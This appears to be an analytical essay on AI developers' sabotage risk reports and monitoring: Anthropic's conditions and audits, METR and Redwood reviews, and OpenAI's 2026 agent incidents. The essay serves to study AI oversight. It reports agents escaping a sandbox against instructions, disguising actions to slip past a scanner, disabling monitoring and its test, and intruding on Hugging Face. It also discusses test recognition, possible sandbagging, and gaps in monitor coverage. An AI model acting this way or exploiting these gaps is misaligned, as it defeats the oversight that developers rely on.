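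Anthropic describes both excluded models as progress towards more robust alignment, so the exclusion did not mean that it considered them more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was by many measures Anthropic's most aligned model yet, but it recognised many of the tests and then generally behaved unusually well. UK AISI and Apollo Research also found greater awareness of testing when they evaluated it. A better audit score can therefore be weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested.

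A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at rate b in the rest and in real use. The rate that evaluators measure is:

(1 − a) × b

If 300 tests show no misbehaviour, the upper limit on the measured rate is about 1%, so the limit on b is 1% divided by (1 − a). That limit is about 1.05% for a model that recognises 5% of the tests and 5% for one that recognises 80%. Opus 4 visibly noticed the test in about 5% of the conversations that the automated auditor produced, and Anthropic saw no significant change in its behaviour when it did. But that figure includes only the cases in which the model mentioned its suspicion, so the true value of a could be higher.

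Evaluation awareness is especially damaging to the report's evidence because that evidence depends on what the model chooses to do. In a control evaluation, the red team instructs the model to attack, so good behavior caused by spotting a test is a problem only if the model is also underperforming. Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the report's conclusion does not automatically extend even to similar models.

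### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and could ask for further evidence. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that Opus 4.1 fell within the argument's scope. It based its judgement about Opus 4.1 on redacted information.

METR considered only two of the redactions material to its assessment: the estimate of the increase in effective compute from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold them, since they would help competitors. Anthropic explained part of its method for estimating compute, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

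METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or reject. Among them were that the model did not do an unusual amount of hidden computation between visible words, that it had no undisclosed affordances that would substantially raise its dangerous capabilities, and that training had not directly rewarded it for making its reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR had interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

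The checklist exposed a mistake about the third assumption. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, so it bears on the claim that Opus 4 cannot hide its reasoning. Anthropic had treated the absence of this pressure as an invariant without checking it properly, even for the model it had studied most closely.

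One of METR's smaller objections is that a very expensive scaffold might make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that take an hour, for example by running the model 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. Voting can help a great deal when errors are independent. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 attempts would be right about 98% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so the gain would usually be smaller, but anyone claiming that Opus 4 is unreliable would still need to state how much computing power the scaffold can use.

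METR kept its conclusion because such scaffolds would be costly and impractical, and because reliable work on hour-long software tasks would still fall far short of what serious sabotage requires. The second reason is stronger in a report meant to cover later models, since costs can fall while people still rely on the argument.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought Opus 4 might be doing significant misaligned reasoning by instinct, without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. Reinforcement learning could have taught the model not to put such reasoning into words. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing anything down, so evaluation awareness could distort the alignment audit more than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's own backdoor test gives this some support, since Opus 4 could tell evaluation messages from real ones with extended thinking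 switched off. METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely and the risk of sabotage low, citing the model's limited capabilities and experience with earlier models. METR's agreement therefore also depends on continuity with earlier models, which rests partly on compute estimates that METR could not verify.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's audits would catch subtle misalignment. Anthropic had tested the audits on models with implanted flaws, but METR thought those flaws were too common and too easily triggered for the tests to be strong evidence. Anthropic later trained three saboteurs from an internal model to see whether its audits would expose them. All three were overt, so even catching them all would not resolve METR's doubt about subtler saboteurs.

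Evaluation awareness remained a problem with later models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

### What an outsider could check

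Readers who can't see the redacted facts can check part of the case for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the automated behavioural audit and the tests of agentic misalignment. METR has published estimates of the length of task that Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 can complete, which are relevant to the claim about complex work.

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell a test from real use. Testing these models in the same setting allows a direct comparison between one that Anthropic's argument covers and one that it leaves out. But a simulation can't show how many Anthropic employees see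 a model's work or what permissions the model has inside the company.

The claim of gradual progress is even harder to check. Anthropic implies that training increased by less than its fivefold limit, since it places Opus 4.1 within scope, but readers cannot tell how much less. Anthropic also omits the SHADE-Arena result for Opus 4.1, stating only that it was no more concerning than the result for Opus 4. Publishing the SHADE-Arena figures would let readers check whether Opus 4.1's written reasoning still revealed what it was doing. It would probably reveal little of commercial value, since Anthropic has already published the figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7.

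## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: stated conditions for when the argument stops applying

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing risk reports regularly and expected to issue a new one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report covers all the company's models, but the part on sabotage concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, as it had for Opus 4 in the pilot.

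The sabotage part is nearly identical to Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This rule specifies which new models need a report, but not how long a report stays valid once something changes.

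Anthropic argues that its usual training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that persist across situations. It says an alignment audit found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also argues that doing ambitious harm despite the company's safeguards would take more ability to reason without visible text and to carry out long plans than Opus 4.6 has. For most routes to harm, the conclusion depends on all of these points, and Anthropic warns that a substantial change in any one of them could substantially increase the risk.

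### Thirteen claims and six limits

As in the pilot, Anthropic lists thirteen claims that its argument depends on, with examples of circumstances that would cast doubt on each. If one of these circumstances occurs, the company must reconsider its assessment but does not have to withdraw it. Six of the claims have a numerical limit.

| Claim | Limit | Reason given for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely deployed model has had an alignment audit | Any new fine-tune, except a patch that uses under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute | Even small amounts of fine-tuning can change alignment |
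| The sabotage tests can detect dangerous abilities | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 | None |
| The model has no new abilities that defeat the audit | Reasoning gains worth at least three months of early-2025 progress beyond Opus 4.6 | None |
| The model has no new abilities that defeat the safeguards | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena | Such a score would clearly be a concern |
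| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a risky setting | None |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or pretraining gains worth five times the compute | None |

Except for the SHADE-Arena score, these all match limits in the pilot, with Opus 4.6 replacing Opus 4 where a limit refers to a particular model. Measuring change from Opus 4.6 is reasonable because Anthropic audited it afresh, but allowing the same amount of change can be riskier when the starting model is stronger. Anthropic says it can no longer tell how far Opus 4.6 is from the level of autonomy that would require stronger safeguards, so three more months of progress could be enough to reach that level.

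### What the limits allow

The reason for auditing nearly every fine-tune supports a low limit, but it doesn't show that a 4% patch is safe. To skip an audit, Anthropic must also have good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours of interest. This requirement is probably more important than the compute limit, since a short fine-tune on when to refuse requests could affect alignment more than a long one on spreadsheets. The exemption covers patches to "a previously evaluated model", so the limit should apply to the total compute of all patches since the last model Anthropic evaluated. If it applied to each patch separately, twenty patches of 4.9% could add up to 98% of the original fine-tuning compute without an audit.

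The two limits on sabotage tests are almost the same. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of its SHADE-Arena attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 16% when it had no written reasoning. Halving its failure rates of 82% and 84% would require success rates of 59% and 58%, just under the 60% in the separate row on safeguards. A successor could triple Opus 4.6's success rate without reaching either limit. A limit set at half the failure rate is looser the more often the original model fails.

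Anthropic argues that a model with an 18% success rate and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. The argument is convincing for a plan that takes many steps. If attempts were independent, a plan that needed three successes would work about 0.6% of the time at the present rate of 18% and about 21% of the time at 59%. For a harmful act that takes a single attempt, even 18% is not very reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that SHADE-Arena has no human baseline or other basis for a precise threshold of concern, so the 60% threshold is a matter of judgement.

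The halving condition also applies to a test called Subversion Strategy, in which a model tries to misbehave so rarely that testers never see it. Anthropic had failed to bring out Opus 4.6's ability on this test and had no confidence in the result, so nobody can reliably tell when a later model fails half as often.

The limit of 25 staff is based on the number of observers and doesn't account for how well they observe. If each of 25 people independently had a 10% chance of noticing a problem, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them noticed it. If each had a 1% chance, that would drop to 22%. Anthropic made only a modest effort to find out how reliably its staff report bad behaviour, and it says that most users of its coding agent approve code changes automatically.

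Anthropic has evidence that could support the fivefold limit. It scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor" for Opus 4.6 and saw no significant increase in reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, apart from some overeager behaviour in tasks that use a computer's graphical interface. But it does not publish the factor, so readers can't tell whether the increase was at least fivefold.

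### A new scaffold with the same weights

One test in the February report involves speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs a calculation on a chip. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up in a new scaffold, more than double its result in Anthropic's standard set-up. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, so the change of scaffold alone moved the model from below that threshold to well above it. The company concluded that its tools might be limiting performance more than the model itself was.

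As in the pilot, no row covers a change of scaffold. The next table shows how the main conditions would apply if the weights stayed the same, judging by their wording.

| Condition | New tool or scaffold | Wider permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A new fine-tune needs an audit | Misses it | Misses them |
| Limits on reasoning gains and training scale | Miss it, because both refer to a new model | Miss them |
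| Halved failure rate, or over 60% on SHADE-Arena | Catch it only if someone reruns the test in the new scaffold | Miss them unless the test includes the new permissions |
| Fewer than 25 staff can see what the model does | Catches it if the scaffold runs out of sight | Misses them if the same staff can still see |
| Experts review all critical safety work | Catches it if the scaffold removes the reviewers | Catches them if the agent may now act without review |
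| Backdoors are hard to insert and weights are hard to steal | Catch it once someone finds the weakness | Catch them once someone finds the weakness |
| An audited model attempts something egregiously misaligned | Catches it after the event | Catches them after the event |

The visibility condition describes "a new model" in a poorly monitored setting. Read literally, it would not cover an existing model moved into such a setting, even though the claim about monitoring would fail in the same way. Anthropic presents the circumstances as examples, so a careful reviewer would read the condition broadly, but an engineer adding a tool might not read it.

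Most of the conditions that could catch wider permissions depend on somebody noticing a problem. The same report describes a better approach. Anthropic runs automatic tests to check that new infrastructure code does not break security invariants, for example that two machines that should not exchange network traffic cannot do so. A test like this works whichever AI model is in use, because it checks the property that the safety argument depends on.

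Changes to scaffolds were already common. In February, Anthropic described the safeguards on its most widely used autonomous coding agents as "evolving rapidly", and it had not designed or evaluated the monitors on those agents for the routes to sabotage that the report considers. Its main monitor for Claude Code, which ran on Opus 4.5, caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. But Anthropic's automatic monitors did not cover every place where staff used its models, so an agent that moved to an uncovered tool would lose that monitor even if its weights stayed the same.

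The 91% detection rate also covers only the monitor, which is the first stage of review. The monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another model then filtered out common false alarms, a third step summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic did not test the filter or the process as a whole. A change to the filter could therefore mean that fewer real attacks reach a person, without affecting the published detection rate.

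### A lighter test for two variants

Anthropic tried a reduced assessment on two models it made by lightly fine-tuning other models. One refuses fewer requests, so that testers can measure what a thief or a determined misuser might get out of the model. The other, Claude Gov, is a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work.

Anthropic is inconsistent about which model the reduced-refusal variant is based on. The introduction to the assessment calls it a version of Opus 4.5, but the heading and the comparisons in the findings refer to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is probably the base. The discrepancy matters because much of the evidence about the variant comes from tests of its base model.

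| | Reduced-refusal variant | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic repeated | The automated behavioural audit, in an updated version | A similar audit with older settings, a simpler scaffold and different comparison models |
| What it inherited from the base model | Evidence on capabilities, behaviour during training, unspoken awareness of tests and, to a lesser extent, internal states | The same |
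| Deception and sabotage | Modest increases, within the range of recent models | Little or no change |
| Effects beyond the purpose of the fine-tune | More lenient when judging other models' harmful behaviour, and slightly more likely to invent information | More willing to help with misuse than Anthropic intended in some cases |
| Remarks about being tested | Fewer | Fewer |

The short audit suggested in the February table for a new fine-tune of the same base model is the same as the pilot's, minus the blackmail scenario. For both variants, Anthropic reports only the automated part and does not say whether they qualified for the small-patch exemption.

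Anthropic expected dramatic but subtle changes in the variants' tendency to scheme to be unlikely, and the audit is consistent with that. It found no readable evidence that the reduced-refusal variant was deliberately underperforming. But the fine-tunes had effects beyond their purpose, which weakens the case for inheriting the other results. For example, the reduced-refusal variant was also significantly more cooperative with instructions telling it that it had already copied its own weights out of the company. A light fine-tune that has this effect might also change behaviour that Anthropic did not retest.

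The drop in remarks about being tested could mislead an evaluator. Anthropic explains that its models tend to bring up testing when they refuse a request, so a model that refuses less also mentions testing less. It expects the reduced-refusal variant to recognise tests about as often as its base model does, so an evaluator who counts such remarks would see an improvement that hadn't happened. This matters especially for Claude Gov, because the pilot argument left out its base model, Sonnet 4.5, partly for being too good at recognising tests.

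A stronger reason for Anthropic to worry less about the reduced-refusal variant is that the company generally keeps it out of Claude Code and other settings with comparable opportunities for sabotage. Claude Gov has real users, and Anthropic has limited visibility into how governments use it. Anthropic argues that governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously and give models fewer powers than Anthropic does. That may well be true, but an audit of the model can't check it because it is a claim about permissions.

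### METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 argument

METR had access to the redacted passages when it reviewed the 11 February version of the standalone report, and it wrote a separate review of a version it received on 3 March. In its review of the February version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It adds that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

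That record is evidence, but a developer cannot have it for a new model when deciding whether to release that model. It is also better at revealing frequent or clumsy misbehaviour than careful sabotage. Anthropic did not monitor its customers' use of the model specifically for sabotage and relied on people to report problems. A control evaluation assumes an adversary that may behave well for months to avoid detection, so a few weeks without incident would do little to lower its upper bound on risk.

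Anthropic again argued from continuity with the previous model, this time Opus 4.5. METR, however, had private information about the changes in scale and training, and judged them significant enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for experiments showing that changes of similar size had not strongly affected alignment before. Such experiments would also provide the missing justification for the fivefold limit.

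METR's other main objection was to the evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR doubted that a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities and wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the audit. Tests that a model has already mastered also weaken the condition about three months of reasoning gains, because they cannot measure how much its successor has improved.

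Anthropic privately told METR that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A corrected score would change the limit for later models. For example, if Opus 4.6's true success rate were 10%, a later model would halve the failures by reaching 55%.

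METR mostly agreed that the risk would also be low for other models within the argument's scope. Its only objection to the list of conditions was that it omitted the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards, which would give Claude more opportunity for sabotage. The February *Risk Report* does not list this claim either. Here too, the safeguards could become weaker while the weights stayed the same.

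### Mythos Preview and the end of the table

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it had released only to a limited group of customers. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic says it is likely to redo the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its overall assessment, but the report has no table of conditions.

This avoids arbitrary numbers but makes the promise harder to check. Even a badly chosen limit of 60% lets readers see when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview allow a rough comparison with the February conditions, though Anthropic does not go through them one by one.

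| February condition | Finding for Mythos Preview | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A newly fine-tuned model | A new model, with a new alignment audit | Yes, and Anthropic repeated the audit |
| A test model gets past the whole audit and could still cause harm | One got past the audit, but the monitors detected its behaviour | In part |
| Reasoning gains worth three months of progress | A larger gap in capability than between earlier releases | Probably |
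| A fivefold increase in training | No public figure | Unclear |
| Over 60% on SHADE-Arena | About 3.8% when the model reasoned at length, up from about 0% | No |

The SHADE-Arena figure counts only runs with long written reasoning, so it is not directly comparable with the 18% for Opus 4.6. When told to act only if confident, Mythos Preview attempted a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on some other tests of covert ability. Anthropic found this surprising and could not rule out deliberate underperformance, though it thought this unlikely.

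Anthropic trained the test model in the second row to misbehave only after working across several sessions with the same stored memory. The audit did not include that situation, so it found nothing wrong. Anthropic notes that a real model with this flaw would do no harm under its staff's current usage, but could start to if a new tool or scaffold created the right conditions. It also lists heavy use of a scaffold new to its staff as a source of the remaining risk. Yet the only reason it states for redoing the analysis is new training runs. A developer following that rule could introduce such a tool or scaffold without starting a new assessment.

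This gap is more serious because monitoring was much sparser outside the most common scaffolds. One monitor checked every response with extended thinking from those scaffolds, for most internal users, but only 5% of similar tool-using responses from elsewhere. If an agent in an uncommon scaffold gave itself away in ten responses, random sampling at that rate would have a 40% chance of catching at least one. Another monitor, which also read the prompts, sampled 25% of the relevant actions in common scaffolds and 0.2% of other tool-using traffic. Moving an agent to a new scaffold could therefore cut the sampling rate by a factor of 20 for the first monitor and 125 for the second.

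### What Anthropic rewrote and tested again

Anthropic gave less weight to continuity because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. It also stopped relying on general limits on the model's capabilities. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might manage every task that the routes to harm required if it had enough computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The argument now depended on whether the model would attempt harm, and on whether it could succeed undetected and without repeated attempts.

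The monitors had changed too, so Anthropic tested them again. It replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 as the monitor model, and later switched from a monitor that answered immediately to one that reasoned first. The reasoning monitor did better on most tests, catching 93% of 69 successful side tasks on an internal benchmark, up from 70% for the earlier version. However, on seven internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, it caught five and the earlier version caught six. That difference is too small to mean much, but it shows how a replacement monitor can do better on average and still miss something the old one caught.

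A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system, and each monitor detected the strongest strategy about 0% of the time. Anthropic doesn't expect Mythos Preview to discover the weaknesses on its own, partly because the model doesn't know about them and gets no feedback to learn from. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of later searches and training data. The safety argument therefore requires the model to stay unaware of the weaknesses. An agent could learn about them through a new search tool or an internal document that describes them, without any change to its weights.

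On a difficult monitoring benchmark, the reasoning monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 63% when a long stretch of harmless work came before the attack. Letting an agent work for longer may therefore reduce its monitor's detection rate, even if developers change nothing else.

Anthropic also discovered a mistake that affected the February argument. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, the code that assigned rewards had access to the model's private reasoning. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had treated written reasoning as useful evidence partly on the premise that it did not directly reward models for how that reasoning looked. That premise was at least partly wrong when the company published it, and none of the thirteen conditions covers such a discovery. METR's checklist had exposed a similar mistake in the pilot.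 Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affects how Mythos Preview reasons.

Some evidence about Mythos Preview came from versions that Anthropic later changed. The most severe incidents, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, all involved earlier versions. Anthropic responded with new training environments that penalised such behaviour. An outside partner also tested an early version and found it more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way. These results are good reasons to look for the same problems in the final model, but they don't measure how often it has them.

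Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The risk was higher because the model was more capable and staff let it work more independently. For example, if a new model were half as likely to attempt harm but three times as likely to succeed when it did, the risk would rise by 50%. Anthropic concludes that safeguards have to improve as models become more capable, because even a model with the same observed tendencies as Mythos Preview would probably get a higher risk rating if it were much more capable.

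In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk because of incidents during its own evaluations, although it said its arguments likely still supported "very low". The condition in the February table closest to these incidents is that an audited model later attempts something egregiously misaligned. A list of conditions can only cover failures that people anticipated, and a rating higher than the arguments support leaves some room for others.

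## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, but the model began working around its restrictions. OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, discovered that some of its tests no longer applied, and withdrew the model. It later restored limited access after further training and with a new monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions.

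### What longer runs changed

When OpenAI's earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying. In one internal test, the new model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block its access to outside sites, and then submitting its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

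The earlier testing in effect assumed that a model would stop when blocked. An earlier model that gave up had hardly tested the sandbox, so its result was weak evidence that the sandbox was secure. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was slight, but a monitor's alarm may come too late to reverse an action that has already gone through.

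Longer runs also change what an old risk bound covers. Suppose a red team ran 300 ten-minute tests of a sandbox and the model never escaped. The 95% upper limit is again about 1%, but it applies to ten minutes of effort. A model that keeps trying for a day has 144 such periods. If the chance of escape were the same in each, the limit for the whole day would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%

The 1% limit can still hold for a model that gives up after its first failure. A persistent model's chance of escape may also change from one attempt to the next, since it can learn from each failure.

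Many of the usual safeguards judge one action at a time, and longer runs also weakened them. In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. It was therefore not scheming, and a monitor that read the whole session could have detected the attempt fairly easily. A control evaluation, by contrast, assumes an adversary that hides such plans.

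### What OpenAI tested before restoring access

OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together. It turned the incidents into new adversarial tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, which its models had been bad at. The new monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely, and users can now inspect long sessions more easily.

OpenAI then put the model back into a few internal environments where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no counts, so the result can't support a risk bound. The model also did not always repeat its earlier actions, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

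The severity ratings call for some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' computing resources. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. No damage followed, but a control evaluation would also consider what the command could have done.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. During that time it kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often, and it says this did not weaken the safeguards. Each adjustment changes the monitor from the version tested earlier, and a monitor that interrupts less may also detect less. Repeating the test in the same environments after each adjustment would be an easy way to check.

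Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI answers that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should give a model limited access at first and be ready to withdraw it. This approach is sensible when failures are visible and small, as these were, but it offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

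### The METR and Redwood review

On 21 July, the day after OpenAI published this account, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, began a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They wanted to estimate how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could, in principle, disable or avoid the monitoring. Each organisation sent one researcher, and until 11 August the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, using OpenAI's devices on its premises. They found several new vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

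They also estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. An agent that misbehaved at random points in that traffic would go unmonitored about 6% to 25% of the time, but one that could choose where to act might avoid monitoring every time, however well the monitor detected misbehavior in the traffic it received.

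The review is strongest as evidence about the system before the change, because the reviewers assessed the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. A safety argument that relied on agents being unable to avoid the monitoring would have been wrong at that date. The vulnerabilities also weaken OpenAI's report that it had seen no serious circumvention by the long-running model, because they still existed when OpenAI restored access. However, the reviewers described what agents could do, which is not evidence that any agent did it.

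OpenAI was expanding the system while the two researchers worked. Assessing it as of a fixed date gave them a stable version to study but excluded later additions. A flaw in code shared by the old and new versions would have remained until someone fixed it, but a review of the old version can't reveal flaws in new code. When METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, the version they had assessed was three months old.

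Most of the public evidence about the period after the review comes from OpenAI itself. The company says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They could have checked each patch by repeating the attack it was meant to stop, which would have taken far less work than a second review. A successful check would show that a known route had closed, but not that few routes remained, and two people had found several new ones in three weeks.

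Readers can judge little of this because OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring fully transparent to the public.

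OpenAI's October disclosures are a reason not to assume that the patches fixed the problem. During two ordinary coding tasks, agents weakened or removed monitoring, in one case along with the automated test meant to guarantee it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off, so that the monitor covered the agent but not the work it had launched. OpenAI has since updated its mandatory reviewer for all internal Codex use to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring.

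After each change, an automated test would be a good way to check the invariant that monitoring is on, like the network tests Anthropic runs on its infrastructure code. But the test is only useful if the agents it protects against can't edit it.

### Replaying recorded incidents

OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the new system and how the company tests it using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming.

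Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes four automated monitoring layers, each using more computing power than the last. First, activation probes screen the traffic. These are lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive workloads, the fourth layer compares the transcript with network records before determining whether to alert a person.

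The probes send the reviewer model everything they flag and a random 5% of the rest. If a new model misbehaved in a way that the probes always missed, it would have to do so in about 59 separate pieces of traffic before the random sample had a 95% chance of including one. This matters less for the riskiest work, because NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model.

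To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the July intrusion with the current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. According to Diario TI, OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors in the tests where the intrusion began, so the replay compares the new monitoring with none.

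A replay works well as a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Because the recorded behaviour stays the same, any difference between two monitors' results comes from the monitors. But a new model may behave differently. Write d(V, B) for the share of harmful runs that monitor V catches when agents behave in manner B. If V₂ is the updated monitor, B₁ the recorded behaviour and B₂ the behaviour of a new model, a replay measures

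d(V₂, B₁)

while a developer who wants to deploy the new model needs

d(V₂, B₂)

The first can substitute for the second only if the monitor performs equally well on both kinds of behaviour, and replaying old incidents cannot show that it does.

A new model may differ in speed. In UK AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. If a new model carried out the July intrusion faster by the same factor, the 30-hour warning would shrink to about 11 hours, which would still be plenty of time. A change in the agents' methods could matter more, because the monitor might then raise no alarm.

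The choice of incidents also tends to make the monitor look more effective than it is. OpenAI can replay only what somebody noticed and recorded, so the set omits misbehaviour that escaped every earlier check. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring in response to the July intrusion and then tested it on that intrusion. A monitor should catch the case that prompted its design, so catching it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle incidents that the designers hadn't seen.

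In OpenAI's July test, by contrast, the model acted again in reconstructed environments, so it could respond to the new safeguards. But a run in which the model behaved well provided no evidence about whether the monitor would have caught the original action. The table compares these tests with two other kinds that OpenAI uses.

| Test | What stays the same | What it can show | What it can miss |
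|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded actions | The agent's behaviour | Whether an updated monitor still catches a known incident | Anything a new model does differently |
| New run in a reconstructed environment | The task and, roughly, the surroundings | How the current model and monitor work together | The original failure, if the model doesn't repeat it |
| Simulated attack | The goal that the testers set | Whether the monitor catches deliberate evasion | Routes that neither the testers nor the attacking model find |
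| Audit of current traffic | Nothing | What agents are doing in real use | Rare events and activity that never reaches the auditors |

Simulated attacks come closest to a control evaluation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitors. If the newest model plays the attacker, such a test gives some evidence about d(V₂, B₂), at least for the attacks that model tries.

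A good simulation can go out of date even if nobody changes it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep checking whether results carry over to deployment. OpenAI compared tests with real use and found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The tests in that study were therefore useful for ranking models but did not give the correct rate of misbehaviour, which is needed for a risk bound. OpenAI says it is still working to cover more scaffolds and longer interactions.

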